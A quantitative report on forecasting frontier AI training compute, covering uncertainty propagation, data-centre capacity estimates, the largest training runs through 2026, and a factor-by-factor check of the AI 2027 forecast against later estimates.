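Epoch AI's model of chip components draws each uncertain input, such as yield, wafer price or manufacturing lag, independently from a triangular distribution. Assuming independence is reasonable for inputs with little in common, like the price of memory and the yield of logic dies, but less convincing for year-end packaging capacity in successive years, because an analyst who overestimates one year may well overestimate the next.

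Epoch AI's model of the largest developers also draws most inputs independently. Epoch AI calls this a simplification for Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs, because the errors in the two estimates could share a cause, or could offset each other if Google buys one type of chip instead of the other. The published total for the two runs from 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e, a ratio of 1.4 between the upper and lower ends. Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends of the separate estimates would raise that ratio only to 1.5.

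The same model uses a correlation of 0.5 for some other pairs, such as DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing and its share of Google's internal computing. Someone who overestimates DeepMind's importance to Google would probably overestimate both shares.

The 2024 scaling forecast's simulation used a Gaussian copula, which correlates inputs without changing the range of each one. Epoch AI lists a correlation of −0.7 between run length and improvements in chip efficiency, because slow improvement gives developers less reason to wait for better chips. It also lists +0.5 between run length and growth in chip production, but its stated reason, that developers will train for longer if chip manufacturing is a constraint, implies a negative correlation.

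The sign of the correlation between chips and run length makes a large difference. The forecast's 80% range spans a factor of 20 for chips and 4.5 for run length. If the two were independent, the range for run compute would span a factor of about 29. A correlation of +0.5 would raise that to 53, and −0.5 would lower it to 13. The published range spans a factor of 50, which suggests that the simulation used a positive correlation. The comparison is rough because the listed correlation is with production growth, not the number of chips, and because uncertainty about utilization also widens the range.

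Dean's forecast for AI 2027 multiplies point estimates and gives no intervals for the runs. If each estimate is a median and the factors are jointly lognormal, the product is the median for the run, however the factors are correlated. But the product alone doesn't show how far the true value might be from it. With a ratio of 13 between the ends of the 90% interval, Agent-1's 4e27 FLOP would have an interval from 1.1e27 to 1.5e28. Nesov's 1.3e27 for a 2026 model is inside that interval, so errors of this size could explain the threefold gap between the two forecasts.

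A forecast that starts from money has a different largest source of error, the amount invested. In its 2025 report on compute thresholds, Epoch AI put the uncertainty at about 300-fold for investment in 2030, but only three- to tenfold for each of the other two factors, hardware performance per dollar and run length. The report's low and high investment scenarios, $30 billion and $1 trillion, are only 33-fold apart. Even with the 33-fold range, investment would account for 54% to 83% of the variance if the three factors were independent.

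The report says these inputs could interact, for instance if heavy investment led to faster chip progress and therefore shorter runs, but it doesn't model this. It does rule out some impossible combinations with a check on electric power. Epoch AI added up the power that all the projected training runs would need in 2030, found the total too high, and cut the projected investment in the largest run by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the high one.

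### What a correlation leaves out

Risk analysts have long warned about simulations that assume independence. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) gives an example with two lognormal factors whose medians are 2 and 5. If the factors are independent, their product has a 6.5% chance of exceeding 14. If their dependence is unknown, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 doesn't cover that whole range. With the usual bell-curve form of dependence, even perfect correlation raises the chance to only about 13%. Two factors can also have zero correlation without being independent. For example, they might be unrelated in most years but both jump in the rare year when a developer gambles on one enormous run.

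The two most uncertain factors, the run fraction and the run length, show how much correlation could matter. If they are independent, there is a 2.6% chance that together they raise the run to more than four times its median. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 8%.

However the run fraction and run length depend on each other, their product can be more than four times the product of their medians only if at least one of them is more than twice its own median. The chance of that is about 10% for the run fraction and 6.5% for the run length, so the chance of a fourfold overshoot can't exceed 17%.

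That limit is a worst case, and most forms of dependence would give a much lower number. But it shows that a forecast's tails are less reliable than its middle, even when the range for each factor is right. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) summarizes methods for accounting for dependence that is only partly known, or not known at all.

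### How a ceiling changes the upper tail

A limit on cluster size breaks the variance formula, because a run stops growing once it fills the cluster.

The table shows the effect on the 2026 estimate, assuming independent errors and a possible ceiling of 1 million H100e. The values come from calculating the distribution numerically.

| Ceiling | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
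| None | 1.0e27 | 3.6e27 | 1.3e28 |
| 1 million H100e, 50% chance | 1.0e27 | 3.1e27 | 1.0e28 |
| 1 million H100e, certain | 1.0e27 | 2.8e27 | 7.2e27 |

Even if a ceiling were certain, the estimate would have some upper tail, because a run at the ceiling can last longer or achieve higher utilization than expected. A 50% chance of a ceiling lowers the interval ratio from 13 to about 10.5.

Having several uncertain limits lowers the estimate further. Suppose that power and network bandwidth each limit a run, with the same median limit and independent errors. The chance that both limits are above that median is 25%, so the run will probably be smaller than the median limit. Epoch AI's 2024 model accounts for this when it estimates a run spread over many sites, by taking the lower of the two limits in each simulated case. If the largest single-campus run is bigger, the model uses that instead.

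### Medians, means and midpoints

A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls its mean above its median. *The Effect Size in Uncertainty Analysis* describes the same problem in health economics, where the average of simulated lognormal values always comes out higher than the central estimate that the analyst put in. The size of the gap depends on the standard deviation of the logarithm:

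**mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

For the 2026 run, σ is 2.58 ÷ 3.29, or 0.78, so the mean is 4.9e27 FLOP, 36% above the median. A lognormal distribution with the median and 50-fold range published in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast would have a mean of about 2.9e30 FLOP, more than three times the median of 9e29.

Multiplying the means of the factors therefore overestimates the median run, and multiplying the midpoints of their ranges overestimates it even more. For a run fraction between 7% and 40%, the midpoint is 23.5%, while the geometric mean (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale) is 17%. For a run of two to nine months, the midpoint is 5.5 months and the geometric mean is 4.2 months. In the 2026 example, using midpoints for all four factors gives 7.5e27 FLOP, about twice the median.

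The median is the better figure for a forecast that should be too high as often as it is too low. The mean is more useful for estimating the total size of many developers' runs, because adding the means gives the mean of the total, which isn't generally true of medians. Multiplying the factors' means gives the mean run size only if the factors are uncorrelated.

### Skipping steps

When a later quantity is known directly, the steps before it are unnecessary. For example, OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 can be estimated from its disclosed 1.9 GW with a ratio of only 1.75, without estimating the world's stock or OpenAI's share of it.

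The table shows how much different starting points would narrow the 2026 range if the remaining errors were independent.

| Starting point | Steps still uncertain | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World stock and developer share, treated as independent | All | 15 |
| Developer's disclosed power | Power conversion, run fraction, run length, utilization | 13 |
| Number of chips in the run | Run length, utilization | 5.6 |
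| Number of chips and length of the run | Utilization | 2.3 |

Knowing the developer's power removes steps but narrows the range only slightly, because the two steps with the widest ranges come later in the calculation. It helps more with distant forecasts. If a developer's plans determined its computing power at the end of 2028 to within a ratio of 2.5, the combined ratio for that year would fall from 21 to 14. Plans can change, so a ratio of 2.5 may be optimistic.

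A second estimate of the same quantity can narrow the range further if its errors are independent of the first estimate's. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips from cloud spending has a ratio of 2.1. If its errors were independent of the power estimate's, averaging the two with more weight on the narrower one would give a ratio of about 1.6. But the spending estimate is also used as evidence that the 1.9 GW figure covers only the computing equipment, so the two estimates are partly linked and the true gain is smaller.

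A forecaster can also skip the separate estimates of run fraction, utilization and run length by scaling up an earlier run. GPT-6 Astra's training used about 1e27 FLOP, when OpenAI had between 1.74 million and roughly 2.5 million H100e, depending on when the run began. If the next run uses as much compute per H100e, a fleet of 6.4 million H100e would support 2.6e27 to 3.7e27 FLOP. This method keeps the three factors consistent with one another, but it assumes that OpenAI will make similar choices, and it would have done badly at predicting GPT-5's training compute from GPT-4.5's.

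## Forecasts checked against known clusters and estimated runs

Forecasts of the largest clusters are easier to check than forecasts of the largest training runs, because a developer can keep the size of a run secret but can't hide a building that draws hundreds of megawatts. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 is especially useful to check because it has a published value for every step in the calculation from the world's AI chips to the largest run.

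### How outsiders measure a cluster

Some owners announce how many chips a site has, as Elon Musk did for the two Colossus data centers near Memphis. For most other sites, Epoch AI starts its estimate with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat, and the fans and chillers that remove it are usually outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them.

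Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how cooling capacity depends on the type of equipment and the number and size of its fans. Two steps then lead from a photograph to a number of chips:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking**

IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw, and the cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

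Most checks are less precise than that. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison, after some tuning on the same data. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. An air quality permit lists a site's backup generators, and companies often install enough of them to cover peak power. Generator capacity is therefore a guide to a site's peak power, though a less reliable one for the largest sites. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 MW including cooling, and settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, which built the site, disclosed that each building has 50,000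 Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Without a disclosure like Crusoe's, Epoch AI has to guess which chips a site uses from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can affect the estimate of computing capacity more than an error in the site's power. In November 2026, according to its change log, *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it had revised the mix of chips. Its estimate of the site's power fell by only 1%.

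For sites that have held the record for computing power, Epoch AI expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and the opening date to be within three months. For other sites, it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. If these ranges are widened to 90% intervals, the upper bound on computing power is about 2 times the lower bound for record-holding sites and 2.8 times for other sites.

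### The largest sites through 2026

The table combines Epoch AI's record of the largest sites with its newer totals for the top five. A dash in the last column means the site is not among those five.

| Site | Users | First large stage (H100e) | End of 2025 | Late May 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Anthropic, previously SpaceXAI | 100,000 (Sep 2024) | 280,000 | 280,000 | – |
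| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 280,000 (Oct 2025) | 280,000 | 560,000 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 300,000 (Jun 2025) | 470,000 | 690,000 | 818,000 |
| Abilene | OpenAI | 130,000 (Sep 2025) | 250,000 | 510,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 (Oct 2025) | 370,000 | 370,000 | 769,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 (Apr 2026) | 0 | 450,000 | – |
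| Prometheus | Meta | 92,000 (Oct 2025) | 92,000 | 760,000 | 770,000 |

The record for computing power at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year between August 2024 and May 2026, doubling every seven months. That rate comes from only ten record-setting data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

Ranking the sites by power would give a different order. New Carlisle can draw 1,037 MW, a quarter more than Abilene's 824 MW, but it has 20% less computing power because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. The power ranking also changes within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second on November 6, with 946 MW. Later that month it was first, with 1,246 MW.

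These totals are not the sizes of training clusters. Colossus 2 has at least three users, including the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and even a site with one user may train several models and serve customers at once. The largest site held only about 3% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025 and about 4% in late November 2026.

The site data also allow a rough check on the projection that 39 million H100e would be in operation at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power. The five largest average 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If all 99 average about 1,000, they hold roughly 16 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that its sites cover 46% of the world's operating AI computing power, which would put the world total at 34 million. The 90% interval for coverage, 30% to 79%, gives totals from 20 million to 52 million. Epoch AI's coverage estimate relies on its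 own chip sales data, so this is a test of consistency rather than independent evidence.

### What earlier work predicted

The April 2025 paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates the trends in the largest systems year by year in a table. Two of the table's rows can already be compared with real sites. The chip counts for those sites are based on an assumed 2.5 H100e per chip.

| | Extrapolated for June 2026 | Prometheus, late May 2026 | Extrapolated for June 2027 | Colossus 2, late November 2026 |
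|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 500,000 | 760,000 | 1 million | 1.475 million |
| AI chips | 300,000 | about 300,000 | 500,000 | about 590,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | about 670 MW | 1 GW | 1.25 GW |

The paper's forecast for June 2026 was almost exactly right on the number of chips but too low on computing power by a factor of 1.5. The extrapolation implied about 1.7 H100e per chip, but by then the largest sites were using more powerful Blackwell chips. Colossus 2 then passed all three of the paper's values for June 2027 about seven months early.

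Part of the miss comes from rounding. The paper's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, applied to the 200,000 H100e that Colossus 1 had in March 2025, gives 630,000 for June 2026 rather than 500,000. The paper also measures H100e in 16-bit arithmetic, which lowers the count for a Blackwell site by about 10%. With both corrections, the trend is only about 10% too low for June 2026.

Power has also grown a little faster than the paper's trend of doubling every year. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In its 2024 scaling analysis, Epoch AI expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and two sites had passed 1 GW by late 2026.

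Epoch AI's record of the largest sites also included projections for the following months, made around the start of June 2026. They were based on construction already under way:

| Site | Projection made around June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 by mid-June | 769,000 in late November |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by late June | 818,000, logged on October 19 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | 1,475,000 in late November |
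| Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | 770,000 in late November |
| Abilene | 1.0 million by November 1 | 1,019,000, logged on November 1 |
| Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by mid-November | below 769,000 in late November |

New Carlisle reached its projected size about four months late, and Prometheus was still 23% short nearly two months after its target date. Abilene appears exactly on time in Epoch AI's log, but Epoch AI generates the log automatically, so the entry may only mean that the scheduled date had arrived.

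Cedar Rapids, a site in Iowa that Meta probably uses, matters most for later forecasts. Epoch AI had expected it to reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, which would have brought the record back up to its trend. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI cut the site's planned size from 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million. Forecasters who had used the site's size as the upper limit for a late-2027 run would now have to lower that limit by more than a third.

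The supply forecasts of 2023 and 2024 were mostly too low. Packaging forecasts missed by factors of up to 2.8, and the supply forecast in Epoch AI's 2024 scaling analysis was also too low. If factories made 2 million H100e in 2024, growth of 2.3-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, would have brought output to 4.6 million in 2025. Companies sold about 12 million that year.

The forecast's starting figure was too low because it counted only Nvidia's H100s, leaving out Google's TPUs and other companies' chips. Its growth rate was about right, since sales grew about 2.5-fold a year. Dean later put 2024 output at 5 million H100e. Growing that figure 2.3-fold gives 11.5 million for 2025, almost exactly what companies sold.

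### How outsiders estimate undisclosed runs

Researchers can calculate a run's FLOP from the model's parameter count and training tokens, or estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, but developers usually publish none of these figures for the most important models.

Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from a remark about cost. For example, Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that to derive a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, which spans about a factor of nine.

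When there isn't even a remark to work from, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Newer models need less compute for the same score, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores can rise with longer reasoning.

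Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. They were 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3.1 405B. If the errors are lognormal, they imply an interval whose upper end is roughly 15 to 25 times its lower end. That ratio is 13 for a supply-based forecast of OpenAI's next run, so benchmark scores are too imprecise to be a good check on such a forecast.

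Two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by about a factor of four. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmarks is 6.4e25 FLOP, while the chips and run length in its separate cost analysis imply 2.7e26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Dean's figure of 3e26 supports the higher estimate. The training run was apparently very large, but the model did not score as well as its size would suggest.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. It rated the compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

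### The largest runs so far

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.7e26–3e26 | Assumed chips and run length |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 or 4.6e26 | Statements by xAI and Musk |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with smaller Claude models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Grok 3 plus an assumed increase |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 1e27 | New York Times figure |
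| Largest 2026 model | 2026 | 1.3e27 | Nesov's estimate from power |

Epoch AI gives two values for Grok 3's training compute, 4.6e26 FLOP in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP and 3.5e26 FLOP in its data on training times. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s until February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3. At their rated 16-bit speed, those chips could have done 7.8e26 FLOP over the 90 days of training listed in Epoch AI's data. The lower value implies 45% utilization and the higher one 59%, which is well above published figures for H100s. The lower value is therefore more plausible, unless xAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic or used other chips too.

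A summary by Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours, which the 200,000 H100s at Colossus 1 could supply in 51 days. The FLOP and chip-hour estimates are consistent only if the chips averaged 56% of their 16-bit rating, or 28% of their 8-bit rating. At a more typical 30% to 45% of the 16-bit rating, the same chip-hours would give 2.7e26 to 4.0e26 FLOP. The chip-hour estimate also depends on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3, so a twofold error would not be surprising.

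GPT-6 Astra's run was about twice as large as Grok 4's, which is plausible given the cluster data. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for the run, and the Abilene cluster held about 250,000 H100e, or 100,000 Blackwells, from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026. The unofficial fact sheet *GPT 6* dates pretraining to roughly January to July 2026. If OpenAI used 250,000 H100e for six months, at 1e15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilization, the run would total 1.2e27 FLOP. It would have occupied 14% of the company's fleet at the end of 2025.

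The dates are the weakest part of that check because they may be outsiders' guesses. A run that lasted only three months would need about twice as many chips or a higher speed per chip. Abilene doubled in size by late May, so OpenAI could also have added chips during the run.

The difference between "nearly 1e27" and 1.3e27 matters a lot for some purposes. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's September 2025 question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), is about whether any developer will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. The newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra is just under that threshold, and Nesov's estimate for the largest 2026 model is just over it. Neither estimate is precise enough to settle the question.

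From Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra, the largest run grew about threefold in 19 months, or twofold a year. Epoch AI's long-run trend for frontier language models is about fivefold a year, which would have taken Grok 3's 3.5e26 FLOP to 4.2e27 by September 2026, four times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. The largest run also grew by less than the largest site, which went from 100,000 to 470,000 H100e between the approximate starts of the two runs.

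The gap is larger for estimates of what was feasible. Training Grok 4, released in mid-2025, took about a twelfth of the 6e27 FLOP that Epoch AI thought a lab could reach with 2024's chips.

### Grading AI 2027

Dean's supply forecast has held up well. The table compares some of its values with later estimates. Several of the forecast values come from multiplying or adding Dean's published numbers, such as 9% of 18 million H100e for the leading developer.

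| Quantity | Dean's value | Later estimate | Dean's value ÷ later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million running | 0.9–1.1 |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | 0.8 |
| xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.62 million | 2.4 |
| Leading developer, 2025 average | 1 million | 0.9 million | 1.1 |
| Leading developer during Agent-1's training | 1.6 million | 1.74 million | 0.9 |
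| Largest run | 4e27 FLOP | 1.0e27–1.3e27 FLOP | 3–4 |

Dean's world total of 18 million is a little low if it counts chips sold and a little high if it counts chips running. It was more accurate than some of his figures for individual companies. Dean expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but xAI's total at the end of the year was less than half that. Google had a million more than Dean's numbers imply, which offset the xAI error.

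The leading developer's computing power was also close to the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 to about 1.7 million H100e during 2025. At a steady growth rate, it would have averaged 900,000 over the year, 10% below Dean's forecast. Dean expected the leader to average 4 million H100e in 2026. If OpenAI reaches 6.4 million, the middle of its projected range, by December, it will average about 3.6 million for the year.

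The forecast for the largest run was much less accurate. Agent-1 was forecast to finish training in February 2026 with 4e27 FLOP, but no known model had come close to that by then. The forecast for Agent-0 was also too early. Dean's table has it finishing in May 2025 with 1e27 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that amount more than a year later.

The AI Futures Project, which made the forecast, reached a similar verdict in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but it had "extremely wide uncertainty" because companies reveal so little about training compute.

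If Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is right, that training run was already 1.7 to 1.9 times the size of GPT-4.5's. Readers may disagree about whether that is "substantially larger", and the uncertainty in both estimates could easily account for the difference.

The project's scores for 2025 also suggest that compute was one of the more accurate parts of the scenario. Progress was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when the project weighted every category of prediction equally, but the average rose to 75% when it weighted every individual prediction equally. The second method gives compute much more influence because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute.

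The runs were smaller than Dean forecast because he overestimated the share of computing power that would go into one model. A lack of money doesn't explain the difference, since he expected the leading company to spend $12.5 billion on computing in 2025 and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains why OpenAI put its effort into reasoning methods instead of a bigger pretraining run. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built on the same pretrained model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

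It is too early to check the forecast for Agent-2, the next model in Dean's table, which trains from April 2026 to March 2027 and reaches 2e28 FLOP. For an OpenAI run that starts at the end of 2026, the 90% interval calculated from current data has an upper bound of 1.3e28 FLOP. Agent-2 would therefore be unusually large even for a run that starts eight months later.

### Comparing 4e27 with 1.3e27, factor by factor

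Nesov's estimate for a 2026 model gives a value for every factor, so it shows where Dean's forecast for Agent-1 may have gone wrong. Nesov started from electric power and didn't use the first two rows of the table, which come from Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. The run fraction is Nesov's 200,000 H100s divided by OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e.

| Factor | Dean, Agent-1 | Nesov, with OpenAI's fleet | Dean ÷ Nesov |
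|---|---|---|---|
| Operating stock | 18 million H100e | 16 million H100e | 1.1 |
| Developer share | 9% | 11% | 0.8 |
| Run fraction | 40% | 11.5% | 3.5 |
| *Chips in the run* | *650,000 H100e* | *200,000 H100e* | *3.2* |
| Rated speed per H100e | 1e15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 2e15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 0.5 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Run length | 8 months | 3 months | 2.7 |
| Run compute | 4.1e27 FLOP | 1.3e27 FLOP | 3.2 |

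Nesov's faster arithmetic makes up for the shorter run, so the totals differ only by the 3.2-fold gap in chips. Nearly all of that gap comes from the run fraction, because the differences in stock and share are small and offset each other. The underlying disagreements are much larger than the gap in totals, since the two runs would differ 34-fold if all six factors had differed in the same direction.

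Cancellation like this makes it risky to correct a forecast one factor at a time. Shortening Agent-1's training run to three months gives 1.5e27 FLOP, very close to Nesov's figure, even though Agent-1 uses more than three times as many chips. Instead changing only the arithmetic to 8-bit and the utilization to 40% raises Agent-1 to 1.1e28 FLOP. Both changes replace Dean's assumptions with Nesov's, but the second moves the total further from Nesov's estimate.

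Nesov's figure of 1.3e27 FLOP is an estimate. At DeepSeek's measured speed, the run would be about 6e26 FLOP, and Dean's forecast would be nearly seven times too high. But Nesov counts only pretraining, and the pretraining part of Dean's forecast would be only 1.5 times Nesov's figure.

A third set of factors comes from the possible GPT-6 Astra run at Abilene, where 250,000 H100e running for six months at 30% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would perform 1.2e27 FLOP. That nearly equals Nesov's total, but the run lasts twice as long and each chip operates at well under half the speed. If the Abilene version is more accurate, Dean was right about utilization and not far off on run length, and most of the error came from the number of chips. Because the two totals are so close, determining which version is right would take a published run length or number format.
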